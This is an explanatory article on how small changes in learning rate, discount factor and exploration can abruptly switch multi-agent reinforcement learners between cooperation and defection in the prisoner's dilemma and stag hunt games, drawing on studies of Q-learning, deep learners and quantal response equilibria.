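# Why small changes in training settings can abruptly change what multi-agent reinforcement learners do

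## Agents that learn together and the settings that control their learning

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several artificial agents are trained in a shared environment, and each learns by trial and error from the rewards that follow its actions. Computer scientists use it to build systems that must act alongside one another, and economists and biologists use it to model how cooperation or collusion arises among parties that each pursue their own gain. Before training starts, whoever runs it has to set a few numbers called hyperparameters, such as how much an agent revises its estimates after each reward. Hyperparameters control how the agents learn and are not themselves learned by the agents.

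A small change in a hyperparameter often has a small effect on what the agents end up doing, but sometimes the effect is large. In *Oases of Cooperation* (Barnett and Burden, 2022), two agents learning a repeated game came to cooperate at a learning rate of one millionth but mostly defected at ten times that rate, the neighbouring value in the search. A factor of ten is a modest step here because practitioners choose learning rates from a range that spans several powers of ten. Such jumps are explained more by how the two agents' learning rules interact than by either rule alone.

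### The games

The game was the prisoner's dilemma, the standard test of cooperation between self-interested players. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, and each receives a payoff that depends on both choices. The table shows one player's payoffs in this game and in a second game, the stag hunt, along with the letters game theorists use for them.

| Outcome for one player | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
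|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate (R) | 3 | 8 |
| This player defects alone (T) | 5 | 2 |
| Both defect (P) | 1 | 1 |
| This player cooperates alone (S) | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player always gets more by defecting, whatever the other player does. A defector gets 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against another defector. If both players defect, each gets 1, whereas each would get 3 if both cooperated. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of a single round, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player would gain by switching alone.

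Repetition matters because a player can respond to a defection in later rounds. If both players know which round is last, they defect in it because nobody can punish them afterward. That removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Without a known end, strategies that reward cooperation and punish defection can sustain cooperation. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Grim trigger cooperates until somebody defects and then defects for good. For an agent that remembers only one round, grim trigger amounts to cooperating only if both players cooperated in the previous round. Tit-for-tat became famous by winning a computer tournament that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, but it no longer comes first. The blog post *A new preprint* (2025) describes the largest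 tournament so far, in which reinforcement learning produced almost all of the top fifteen strategies.

The stag hunt is an easier problem. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. With the payoffs in the table, which come from *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026), a player has no reason to defect against a cooperator, since defecting would earn 2 instead of 8. The risk in cooperating is that the other hunter defects. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, and a player's better choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If the partner cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns 8p on average and defecting earns 2p + (1 − p), so cooperating is better when p exceeds 1/7.

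### How one agent learns

A reinforcement learning agent observes a situation, acts, receives a reward, and does this many times over. Its policy is the rule by which it picks actions from what it observes, and training changes the policy so that the rewards add up to more. Q-learning, the method behind much of the theory, does this by keeping a table. Each entry Q(s, a) estimates the total future reward that the agent will collect if it takes action a in situation s and acts as well as it can afterwards. An agent that plays the prisoner's dilemma and remembers one round has eight entries: four possible previous rounds times two actions. After each round the agent corrects one of them:

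Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward received, s′ is the new situation, and max Q(s′, a′) is the agent's current estimate of the best it can do from there. The sum r + γ max Q(s′, a′) is a new estimate of what the action was worth, and the bracket is the error in the old one. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that error the agent corrects. Suppose an entry is 10, the agent receives 3, its estimate for the next situation is 20, and γ is 0.9. The new estimate is 3 + 18 = 21, so the error is 11. A learning rate of 0.1 moves the entry to 11.1, and a rate of 0.5 moves it to 15.5.

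A high learning rate (α) makes an agent adapt quickly, but each new reward overwrites much of what it learned from earlier ones. *Emergence of cooperation* (2026) adds reputations to Q-learning, and in its simulations, raising α with the discount factor (γ) held at 0.9 moved the agents from high cooperation to full defection. Overwriting is a plausible reason, but the cooperation curves alone do not establish it.

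The discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent gives to a reward one step later. A reward two steps away is weighted by γ², and so on, so an endless series of rewards of 3 is worth 3/(1 − γ), which is 6 when γ is 0.5 and 30 when it is 0.9. Changing γ changes what the agent is trying to achieve, so we should expect its behaviour to change too. One would expect α to affect how quickly and steadily the agent learns, but not the behaviour it eventually settles on.

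An agent that always took the action with the highest entry might never discover that another was better, so it has to explore. Under the epsilon-greedy rule, it usually takes the highest-rated action but picks at random with probability ε. Papers define ε slightly differently, which matters when comparing their values. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues, 2025) draws the random action from all available actions, so with two actions, an ε of 0.2 gives the lower-rated one a 10 per cent chance. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2023) gives the lower-rated action the full 20 per cent.

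The softmax rule instead chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/T), where T is the temperature. If one of two actions has an entry 1 higher than the other, the agent picks it 73 per cent of the time at T = 1 and practically always at T = 0.1. Unlike epsilon-greedy choice, softmax makes large mistakes rarer than small ones. Dolgopolov (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in a Prisoner's Dilemma*, proved that as exploration approaches zero, Q-learners without memory always end up defecting under epsilon-greedy choice, but under softmax they learn to cooperate for some combinations of learning rate and payoffs.

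Larger problems have too many situations to list in a table. A deep Q-network (DQN) replaces the table with a neural network that estimates the Q-values. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a network that outputs the action probabilities directly, and discourages large policy changes in a single update.

### What a second learner changes

In an environment with fixed rules, a single agent using Q-learning is guaranteed to find an optimal policy if it explores exhaustively and its learning rate shrinks suitably. This guarantee no longer holds when a second agent is learning too, because each agent treats the other's moves as part of its environment, and that environment changes whenever the other agent updates. This is called non-stationarity. An agent may learn a good reply to its partner's behaviour just as the partner changes that behaviour. Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi (2025),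 in *An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, therefore write the learning of two agents as a pair of coupled equations, in which each agent's next parameters depend on experience that both agents' policies produced.

When agents learn together, their learning rates also determine which of them adapt faster to the others. In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026), a simulated population whose members all climbed their payoff gradient at a rate of 0.2 converged to unconditional defection. Members of a second population had the same goal but drew their rates at random between 0.01 and 0.39, which kept the expected rate at 0.2. This population converged to a generous form of tit-for-tat that forgives some defections, with payoffs close to the best possible.

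When a Q-learner with one round of memory plays against a copy of itself, three policies can be fixed points, meaning that the expected updates leave them unchanged. As Bertrand and colleagues recount, these are always defect, grim trigger, and win-stay, lose-shift, which cooperates if both players made the same move last time and defects otherwise. Win-stay, lose-shift is a fixed point only if the agents value the future enough and explore little. Tit-for-tat is not a fixed point, because it responds to the other player's last move, while the best reply to a tit-for-tat player depends on one's own last move, which that player is about to copy. A pair of learners may therefore have both cooperative and uncooperative fixed points, and they may not reach a cooperative one even if it exists.

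### Attractors, basins and bifurcations

Learning settles towards an attractor, which may be a stable fixed point, a cycle that the agents repeat, or a "strange" attractor, which is a bounded region where their behaviour stays irregular. An attractor's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which learning reaches it.

Schaefer (2022), in *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, pictures the repeated game as a landscape in which the players roll downhill. Let the position along the ground be p, the probability that a player uses grim trigger instead of always defecting. There is a valley at p = 0, where everyone defects, and another at p = 1, where everyone cooperates. Between them lies a ridge, at the point where the two strategies earn the same. For payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 the ridge works out at

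p = (1 − γ) / (3γ − 1)

At a discount factor of 0.9 the ridge is at about p = 0.06, so nearly every starting point leads to cooperation. At 0.6 it is at p = 0.5. In effect, the prospect of future rounds has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which cooperating is the better choice if the partner is likely enough to cooperate. As γ falls to 0.5, the ridge reaches p = 1 and the cooperative valley disappears; below that value only defection is stable. The value 0.5 is a bifurcation, a setting at which attractors appear, vanish or change stability. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) maps the number of stable equilibria against the discount factor and an exploration parameter, for games with a changing environment. There is a bifurcation wherever that number changes on the map.

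Behaviour can also jump without a bifurcation. Suppose that every run starts at p = 0.5. At γ = 0.59, the boundary between learning to defect and learning to cooperate is at p = 0.53, so the players end up defecting. At γ = 0.61, the boundary is at p = 0.47, so they end up cooperating. Both outcomes are stable at both settings, but the boundary has moved from above the starting point to below it.

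Actual learners are more complicated than a ball on a slope. Two Q-learners with one round of memory move in a sixteen-dimensional space, and exploration keeps disturbing their paths, sometimes pushing them over a ridge. Still, Schaefer found that a quantity computed from the landscape predicted where cooperative strategies began to appear in his simulations, after he corrected for learning rate and exploration. He presents this as an empirical regularity and leaves the theory to later work.

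### What "phase transition" means

Researchers often call these jumps phase transitions. *Collective cooperative intelligence* (Barfuss, Flack and colleagues, 2025) lists the term with "regime shift" and "bifurcation" among the names for a large effect of a small change in a parameter, and compares this effect to water freezing or boiling at a particular temperature.

In physics the term is narrower and strictly applies only to systems of so many particles that the number can be treated as infinite. Properties such as density change truly abruptly only in that limit; in a finite collection of particles, the averages change smoothly, if very steeply. Two agents are not a large system, and the sudden changes in the landscape picture come from a different idealisation, in which learning has no noise and unlimited time. If the noise never stops, a jump may turn into a steep slope. The Q-learners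 in Meylahn and Schäfer's *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (2026) explore at a constant rate and keep switching between strategies, so the two researchers measure cooperation as a share of time, which can rise continuously from low to high. "Sharp transition", meaning a large change in learned behaviour over a small change in a setting, is the safer name because it implies nothing about the size of the system.

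Physicists also separate discontinuous transitions from continuous ones. Boiling is discontinuous because density jumps when water turns to steam at the same temperature. A heated iron magnet loses its magnetisation continuously, though more and more steeply as it nears a critical temperature. Among learners, a discontinuous transition moves behaviour to a distant attractor. It often brings hysteresis, which means that as the setting moves back, behaviour does not switch back at the same value. In the landscape above, a pair that has settled into cooperation at γ = 0.7 keeps cooperating if γ drops to 0.55, although a new pair starting from p = 0.5 would defect at that value.

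Whether a transition looks abrupt or gradual can depend on what the experimenter measures. Runs that all start from p = 0.5 switch from defection to cooperation at γ = 0.6. If the starting points are spread evenly instead, the share of runs that end in cooperation climbs from zero at γ = 0.5 to 31 per cent at 0.55, 50 per cent at 0.6 and 94 per cent at 0.9. This share rises steeply at first but does not jump, even though each run ends in either cooperation or defection. Barfuss and colleagues found the same pattern in a model of two learners whose defections could degrade their environment. Average cooperation rose smoothly with the discount factor, while the quartiles of the runs changed abruptly.

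## Isolated regions of cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

The jump from cooperation to defection described at the start comes from a larger set of experiments by Barnett and Burden. They looked for hyperparameters, and ways of presenting the game, that would lead deep reinforcement learners to cooperate without becoming exploitable. They found a few small areas of cooperation, which they called oases. Later studies of simpler learners found one large area of cooperation instead.

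### How the experiments worked

Barnett and Burden trained DQN and PPO agents to play the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, usually for 100 rounds. Each agent saw a record of the moves so far, with the latest round first and zeros for the rounds still to come. Barnett and Burden varied the learning rate and the discount factor γ, training new agents for each combination, or cell.

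Agents facing a fixed opponent trained for 200 iterations, and pairs of learners trained for 100. One iteration is 1,000 rounds for DQN and 4,000 for PPO, so a DQN pair played 100,000 rounds and a PPO pair 400,000.

Total reward is a poor guide to what an agent has learned. An agent that always cooperates does well against tit-for-tat, but any defector can exploit such an agent. Barnett and Burden therefore used two other measures. Tit-for-tat similarity is the fraction of situations in which the agent makes the move tit-for-tat would make. The cooperation rate is the fraction in which it cooperates. They computed both on sampled states, which are possible histories drawn at random. For pairs of learners they also computed them on observed states, the histories that arose when the two trained agents played 20 games together.

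The table gives the scores of five simple policies. The sampled scores are calculated with each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round equally likely. The observed scores come from each policy playing 100 rounds against a copy of itself.

| Policy | Similarity, sampled | Cooperation, sampled | Similarity, observed | Cooperation, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
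| Grim trigger | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Always cooperate | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always defect | 0.5 | 0 | 0.99 | 0 |

Observed similarity barely distinguishes these policies, because two agents that always defect appear to copy each other's moves. Barnett and Burden warn that this resemblance to tit-for-tat is an illusion. A low sampled similarity rules out tit-for-tat but not cooperation. Win-stay, lose-shift scores 0.5, the same as random play, although two agents using it cooperate in every round.

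### One learner against a fixed opponent

In the first experiments only one agent learned, and its opponent always played tit-for-tat. Over 100 rounds, always cooperating earns 300 against this opponent and always defecting earns 104. The best plan is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, which earns 302. Many agents nevertheless learned to defect every time. In some parts of the map, cells where the agent always defected lay right next to cells where it always cooperated. Barnett and Burden suggest that an agent slow to learn how tit-for-tat responds provokes many defections, then learns to defect to limit its losses.

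None of these agents learned tit-for-tat, since agents get no practice in retaliating against an opponent that never defects first. The next opponent played tit-for-tat up to a random round and defected from then on. To do well, an agent had to cooperate at first and stop once the opponent began defecting. The best agents reached a tit-for-tat similarity of 0.80 to 0.85, depending on the algorithm and the network. For DQN, the region of high similarity had sharp edges, set mainly by the learning rate, and outside it the agents almost always defected. The PPO results were patchier. At low learning rates, PPO agents behaved almost at random, as if they had learned nothing, and at high rates they tended to always cooperate or always defect.

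PPO's best cell had a learning rate of 0.0001 and a γ of 0.96. In an adjacent cell, with a learning rate of 0.0003 and a γ of 0.95, the agent's policy had no correlation with tit-for-tat. Because both settings differ, this comparison can't show which one mattered. The learning rate triples, while the change in γ is slight and lowers the weight of a reward ten rounds in the future from 0.66 to 0.60.

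One step of the search is a threefold or tenfold change, so calling it "small" needs some care. Behaviour might change gradually between the two cells, or change back and forth several times.

Two agents adapting to each other cannot have caused these jumps, because the opponent's rule never changed. But the opponent did respond to the agent's moves, which is enough to produce the spiral of early defections that Barnett and Burden describe.

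### Two learners

Barnett and Burden then trained two agents together, with the same algorithm and network design but separate weights. In games of exactly 100 rounds, DQN agents learned to defect almost everywhere on the map. PPO agents defected most of the time, though less consistently. Game theory predicts defection here because the agents could see their record filling up and so tell when the last round had come.

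Next, each game ended at a random round between 1 and 100, so that the last round would not be known in advance. The agents cooperated no more than before, even when they received no signal that a game had ended. Barnett and Burden conclude that a cooperative equilibrium existed but that agents starting from random weights had trouble reaching it.

A simpler explanation is that the random ending left the standard argument for defection intact. No game could run past 100 rounds, and the agents still saw the full history, so an agent that reached round 100 could know it was the last.

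### Shorter memory

Two learners cooperated only when Barnett and Burden kept the random ending and cut the history to the last five rounds or the last one. An agent that sees only one round cannot count how many have passed, so it cannot plan around round 100. It also has far fewer policies to choose from. One round has four possible outcomes, so with two actions there are 16 fixed rules, leaving aside the opening move. Five rounds have 1,024 possible histories, so there are 2^1,024 rules.

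DQN agents with one round of memory still always defected, and PPO agents with five rounds still failed to cooperate. The other two combinations produced isolated regions of cooperation. PPO agents with one round of memory cooperated with each other at a learning rate of one millionth and a γ of 0.9. DQN agents with five rounds were moderately cooperative in a small area around a learning rate of 0.00005 and a γ of 0.8.

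Even a learning rate of one millionth can change an agent a lot, because PPO made many small updates. It went through each batch of 4,000 rounds 20 times in groups of 32, which makes about 2,500 updates per iteration and 250,000 over the whole training.

In the neighbouring PPO cell, with a learning rate of 0.00001 and the same γ of 0.9, one agent learned tit-for-tat and the other learned to defect. When they played each other, both mostly defected. With these payoffs, grim trigger can sustain cooperation at a γ of 0.5, well below the value used here, so impatience does not explain why the agents failed to cooperate.

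The two agents in that cell had the same algorithm, network design and hyperparameters, so only chance, through their random starting weights and random moves, could have led them to learn different strategies. The settings therefore did not determine what an agent learned, at least in that cell. Another seed might have produced two defectors, or two agents playing tit-for-tat.

Barnett and Burden mention no repeated runs with different seeds, so each cell may rest on a single run. When a sweep tests many cells once each, a few lucky runs can look like isolated regions of cooperation. Barnett and Burden call cutting the history to one round by far their most effective measure, but it helped only PPO. For DQN, five rounds worked better than one. Memory length doesn't obviously explain this reversal, which is another reason for caution.

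### Pretraining

In the last experiments, agents trained for 200 iterations against a fixed opponent and then for 200 more with each other. The hyperparameters stayed the same throughout, so this tested whether the starting point matters.

DQN agents that had learned to cooperate with tit-for-tat switched to constant defection almost as soon as they played each other. Agents trained against the opponent that turns to defection cooperated for longer. Their similarity to tit-for-tat started at about 0.8 but then fell, and they ended up defecting more often than cooperating.

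PPO agents did better, using the learning rate (0.0001) and γ (0.96) that had worked best against a fixed opponent. After pretraining against the opponent that turns to defection, they quickly lost their resemblance to tit-for-tat but still cooperated in about 90 per cent of sampled situations. This fits the idea that there are two basins of attraction and that pretraining places the agents in the cooperative one. The agents were also easy to exploit, because they cooperated after nearly every history, even with defectors.

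### What makes a region isolated

On a map with the learning rate on one axis and γ on the other, a cell is cooperative if agents trained there cooperate more than half the time, averaged over many seeds. Two cooperative cells belong to the same region if one can be reached from the other by steps between cooperative cells that share a side. An isolated region covers a small part of the map and has defecting cells on every side. If all the cooperative cells instead form a single region, cooperation is connected.

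The definition averages over seeds because a single run cannot show whether a cell usually produces cooperation. It excludes regions at the edge of a sweep, since the cells beyond the edge might also be cooperative. A region that looks isolated on a map of two hyperparameters may join another region when a third hyperparameter, such as the exploration rate, changes.

Isolated and connected regions can both have either sharp or gradual edges. Barnett and Burden's neighbouring cells are evidence of a large change over one step of the search. They are weaker evidence of isolation, because showing that requires results from the cells on all sides and from repeated runs.

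### Connected regions in tabular Q-learning

Maps of Q-learners that use tables look quite different. In *Emergence of Cooperation in Two-agent Repeated Games with Reinforcement Learning*, Ding, Zheng and colleagues (2023) studied a case close to Barnett and Burden's, with two agents that each remember one round. Mutual cooperation pays 1 and mutual defection pays 0. Defecting against a cooperator pays 1 + b and leaves the cooperator with −b. On their map, b, the temptation to defect, is 0.2. They averaged 50 runs per cell, after discarding the first 4 million rounds of each run.

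Cooperation was high in a single region, where the learning rate α is low and γ is high. Agents that learned fast and cared little about the future always defected. When α and γ were both low, agents cooperated some of the time. The high-cooperation region has two boundaries, which Ding and colleagues derived from the Q-values and found to match their simulations well:

γ = ½ [√(5 − 2b + b²) − 1 − b]

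α = b / (1 + b − γ²)

With b = 0.2, the first formula gives a lowest γ for high cooperation of about 0.48. The second gives the highest learning rate, which rises smoothly from 0.24 at γ = 0.6 to 0.36 at γ = 0.8 and 0.51 at γ = 0.9.

The second formula comes from a pattern in which one agent normally cooperates while the other exploits it by defecting every second round. Occasionally the cooperator defects by accident in the same round as the exploiter. The exploiter then lowers its estimate of the value of defecting by an amount that depends on α. The boundary is where this lowered estimate equals the value of steady cooperation. The simulations show that cooperation occurs on the side with slower learning.

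Inside the region, both agents play win-stay, lose-shift, so a defection brings prompt retaliation and then a return to cooperation. Near the boundary, agents more often cooperate again right after their partner has exploited them. Ding and colleagues see this tolerance as an early sign that cooperation is about to break down, because it rewards exploitation.

Cooperation appears in the same range of settings in larger populations. *Evolution of cooperation in the public goods game with Q-learning* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studied 10,000 agents on a square grid. In a public goods game, each player can pay one unit into a shared pot, which is multiplied by a factor r and split equally among all players, whether they paid or not. With groups of five and an r of 3.32, a player gets back only 0.66 of each unit it pays in, so it always earns more by not paying. The agents contributed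 only when the learning rate α was small and the discount factor γ was large.

Most agents in the corner still defect, with contributors scattered among them. At an α of 0.1 and a γ of 0.9, agents begin to contribute only when r exceeds about 3.29, and the map uses a value just above that. When agents could also stay out of the game for a fixed income, contributors appeared in the same corner, but defectors were rare across the whole map because agents stayed out instead.

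*Emergence of cooperation* studies a population of the same size playing the prisoner's dilemma with reputations. An agent's reputation rises when it cooperates and falls when it defects. The better its neighbours' reputations, the more weight the agent gives to their average payoff and the less to its own. When α and γ were each varied from 0.02 to 0.98, cooperation again emerged only at small α and large γ.

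This map shows a connected region of cooperation at a temptation b of 0.42, close to a sharp transition. Up to that value, the population could reach full cooperation at every simulated speed of reputation change, but at somewhat higher temptation it switched abruptly to full defection. At 0.47, some runs ended with everyone defecting and others with about 80 per cent cooperating.

Meylahn and Schäfer also found that, for two learners that keep exploring, a simple boundary based on the gaps between Q-values worked well for classifying whether cooperation dominated in a simulated setting. It scored between 0.85 and 0.95 on a classification measure for which 1 is perfect. A boundary of this kind would do poorly if cooperation were scattered across many small regions.

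The corner does not appear in every setting, however. In *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning* (2026), raising the learning rate α reduced cooperation when agents observed few neighbours but increased it when they observed many. An agent with many neighbours faces more possible situations and meets each one less often, so a slow learner takes too long to learn what to do in them.

### Why the maps might differ

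The studies differ in much more than whether agents use tables or neural networks.

| | Barnett and Burden | Ding and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues | *Emergence of cooperation* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learners | 2 neural networks | 2 tables | 10,000 tables | 10,000 tables |
| What an agent observes | All rounds, the last five or the last one | The last round | Whether most of its 4 neighbours cooperate | Number of cooperators among itself and 4 neighbours |
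| Training before measurement | 100,000 rounds (DQN) or 400,000 (PPO) | 4 million rounds | 500,000 rounds | Until cooperation is steady |
| Averaging per cell | No repeats mentioned | 50 runs | 100 measurements | At least 20 runs |

The payoffs may matter as much as anything in the table. Suppose two agents play win-stay, lose-shift and one of them defects once. Under Barnett and Burden's payoffs, the defector gets 5, then both agents defect for one round and get 1 each, and then cooperation resumes. Over those two rounds the defector collects 5 + γ, compared with 3 + 3γ for continuing to cooperate. Cooperating is better only if γ exceeds 1, which is impossible. Under Ding and colleagues' payoffs, defecting yields 1.2 and cooperating yields 1 + γ, so cooperating is better for any γ above 0.2. Both results follow from Bertrand and colleagues' general condition that γ must exceed (T − R)/(R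 − P).

So the policy that sustains cooperation in Ding and colleagues' map is not an equilibrium in Barnett and Burden's game at any discount factor. Agents with one round of memory can still use grim trigger, but then one accidental defection ends cooperation. This could explain why Barnett and Burden found so little cooperation, though not why they found it in separate regions.

The learning rates are not comparable either. In a table, the learning rate scales a change to a single entry, whereas in a neural network it scales a change to weights that the agent uses in many situations. An update based on one situation can therefore alter the network's behaviour in others, which might make the results of deep learning more erratic.

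Neural networks do not always produce patchy results, though. Bertrand and colleagues found that deep Q-learners with one round of memory can learn to cooperate, whereas Barnett and Burden's DQN agents with the same memory always defected. Bertrand and colleagues used different payoffs and had each agent play against a copy of itself, so the two players could not diverge as the PPO agents did. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes a DQN-based model in which raising γ enlarged clusters of cooperators until everyone cooperated.

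*How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a broader check in which a single DQN controlled all the agents. Cooperation fell steadily as exploration increased, whatever the network size, discount factor, optimiser, loss function or amount of stored experience. The sweep did not vary the learning rate, the setting that changed most between Barnett and Burden's neighbouring cells.

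## Exploration rate: how an equilibrium can vanish

In that last sweep, cooperation fell steadily as exploration increased, but in some games it ends abruptly. Mathematicians have proved that a cooperative equilibrium can disappear above a certain exploration rate, which they can calculate for the smallest games. The proofs apply to agents without memory, whose learning can be described by one equation.

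### The smooth Q-learning equation

An agent that remembers nothing faces the same situation in every round, so it needs only one estimate per action. When it takes action i and receives a reward r, it adds α(r − Q_i) to its estimate Q_i. It chooses action i with probability x_i, using the softmax rule at temperature T.

Kianercy and Galstyan (2011), in *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games*, turned this procedure into a differential equation. They assumed that the agent samples its actions many times between corrections, so that each estimate moves smoothly towards u_i, the average reward its action currently earns. The probabilities then change as follows:

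rate of change of x_i = x_i [ (u_i − ū) − T (ln x_i − Σ x_j ln x_j) ]

Here ū is the agent's average reward over all its actions. The learning rate α does not appear because it affects only how fast the agent moves along its path, and Kianercy and Galstyan absorbed it into the unit of time. Leonardos and Piliouras call this kind of learning smooth Q-learning in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning* (2020).

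The payoff term, u_i − ū, raises the probability of any action that earns more than the agent's average. The entropy term, multiplied by T, raises the probability of rare actions and lowers that of common ones. Entropy, −Σ x_j ln x_j, measures how evenly the agent spreads its choices. With two actions, it ranges from 0, when the agent always picks the same one, to 0.69, when it picks each half the time. In effect, the agent earns a bonus of T times its entropy on top of its reward. Developers of deep reinforcement learning often add such a bonus explicitly, and *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* derives an equation of the same form for agents trained with this bonus.

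The probabilities stop changing when the square bracket is zero for every action. Then u_i − T ln x_i must be the same number for all of the agent's actions, which gives

x_i = exp(u_i/T) / Σ exp(u_j/T)

This resembles the softmax rule, but u_i depends on what the other agents do, so the condition has to hold for all of them at once. A joint policy that satisfies it is a quantal response equilibrium, an idea the economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995. Their general definition, which *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) restates, allows any continuous response rule that gives some probability to every action and higher probability to better actions. In the softmax version, the equilibria approach Nash equilibria as T approaches zero and random play as T grows very large.

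### A stag hunt with rising exploration

Leonardos and Piliouras use a stag hunt with these payoffs:

| This hunter's choice | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 3 | 0 |
| Hare | 2 | 1.5 |

If the partner hunts stag with probability x, hunting stag earns 3x and hunting hare earns 2x + 1.5(1 − x). The difference is 2.5x − 1.5, so hunting stag is better when x exceeds 0.6. Without exploration, the hunters therefore have two stable equilibria, one where both always hunt stag and one where both always hunt hare.

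Now let both hunters explore at the same temperature. With two actions, the equilibrium condition becomes

ln(x/(1 − x)) = (2.5x − 1.5)/T

Choosing x and solving for T is easier, and gives T = (2.5x − 1.5)/ln(x/(1 − x)). As x goes from 0.6 to 1, T rises from zero to a maximum of about 0.363, at x = 0.82, and then falls back to zero. So there are two equilibria with x above 0.6 at every temperature below 0.363, and none at higher temperatures. Another equilibrium, in which the hunters mostly hunt hare, exists at every temperature.

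| Temperature T | Hare equilibrium | Unstable equilibrium | Stag equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | below 0.001 | 0.62 | above 0.999 |
| 0.3 | 0.007 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| 0.35 | 0.015 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 0.36 | 0.017 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 0.37 | 0.019 | none | none |
| 0.5 | 0.064 | none | none |
| 1 | 0.35 | none | none |

The entries are the probability that each hunter hunts stag. The unstable equilibrium separates the two basins of attraction. As T rises, the stag equilibrium falls and the unstable equilibrium rises until they meet at 0.82 and both vanish, which is called a saddle-node bifurcation. A pair of hunters that was hunting stag more than 80 per cent of the time can then settle only at about 2 per cent.

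The cause is feedback between the hunters. When one hunts stag a little less often, stag becomes less rewarding for the other, who then also hunts it less often. In log-odds, ln(x/(1 − x)), a small drop by one hunter eventually causes a drop 2.5x(1 − x)/T times as large in the other. At the stag equilibrium for T = 0.3, this multiplier is 0.41, so disturbances die out. At the unstable equilibrium it is 1.7, so they grow. The multiplier equals 1 where the two equilibria meet.

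A single learner would show no such jump. If its partner always hunted stag with probability 0.95, raising T from 0.35 to 0.37 would lower the learner's probability of hunting stag from 0.92 to 0.91. When both hunters learn, the same increase lowers it from 0.88 to 0.02.

Just above the threshold, the collapse starts slowly. At T = 0.37, the hunters drift away from x = 0.82 about nineteen times more slowly than at T = 0.5, so a short training run could end before x falls far.

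### Why lowering exploration does not restore stag hunting

Suppose the hunters start by hunting stag at T = 0.1. If T rises slowly to 0.35 and then returns to 0.1, they end where they began. If it rises to 0.37 and stays there long enough, they switch to hare. When T then returns to 0.1, the stag equilibrium exists again, but hunters reach it only if their probability of hunting stag starts above 0.62. For these two it is now close to zero, so they keep hunting hare, and the game therefore shows hysteresis.

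Once the hunters have switched to hare, no change in temperature makes them jump back to stag. This differs from many systems with hysteresis, where moving the setting far enough the other way triggers a jump back. The formula for T is negative between x = 0.5 and x = 0.6, so no equilibrium exists in that range at any temperature, and the hare equilibria are cut off from the stag equilibria. To hunt stag again, the hunters would need another change, such as new starting estimates or different payoffs.

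Training often begins with a lot of exploration and then reduces it. In this game, such a schedule makes the hunters' initial estimates irrelevant. At T = 1 they settle at x = 0.35, and as T falls they follow the hare equilibrium down to x = 0. *Equilibrium notions and framing effects* (2010) describes the general rule that one branch of softmax equilibria starts from uniformly random play and leads to a single Nash equilibrium as choices become exact. Economists have used this branch to select among equilibria. Designers of learning algorithms may also add randomness so that only one equilibrium remains, as *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* describes. In the stag hunt, this works only above T = 0.363, and the remaining equilibrium is the worse one.

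With other payoffs, the same process can move learners to the higher-paying equilibrium. Kianercy and Galstyan's stag hunt pays 6 for a joint stag hunt, 0 for hunting stag alone, 3 for hunting hare alone and 2 when both hunt hare. Stag is the better choice if the partner hunts it with a probability above 0.4. Solving the same condition shows that the hare equilibrium disappears when T rises to about 0.73, and that the hunters then hunt stag 98 per cent of the time. They continue to hunt stag when T falls again.

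In symmetric games like these, the surviving equilibrium is the risk-dominant one, whose action earns more against a partner who picks at random. Exploration makes each agent's choices more random, which favours that action. In the first stag hunt, hare earns 1.75 against a random partner and stag earns 1.5. In the second, stag earns 3 and hare earns 2.5.

The size of the rewards matters too, because only their ratio to T enters the equation. Halving every reward has the same effect on behaviour as doubling T. Wolpert, Harré and colleagues (2010), in *Hysteresis effects of changing parameters of noncooperative games*, used this to model taxes. They found ways for a government to raise taxes gradually and then return them to their original rates, leaving both players better off than before. They also warned that when the settings are close to the point where a good equilibrium vanishes, a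 small disturbance may push players out of it, and restoring the original settings would not bring them back. They suggested that it may be worth accepting a lower total payoff to stay away from such points.

### What Leonardos and Piliouras proved

Leonardos and Piliouras extended the analysis to weighted potential games with many agents and actions. In these games, whenever an agent gains by switching actions, a single function called the potential rises in proportion to that gain. They proved that smooth Q-learning in these games always converges to a connected set of quantal response equilibria, even if the agents explore at different rates. The proof adds each agent's entropy, multiplied by its exploration rate, to the potential and shows that learning always increases this sum.

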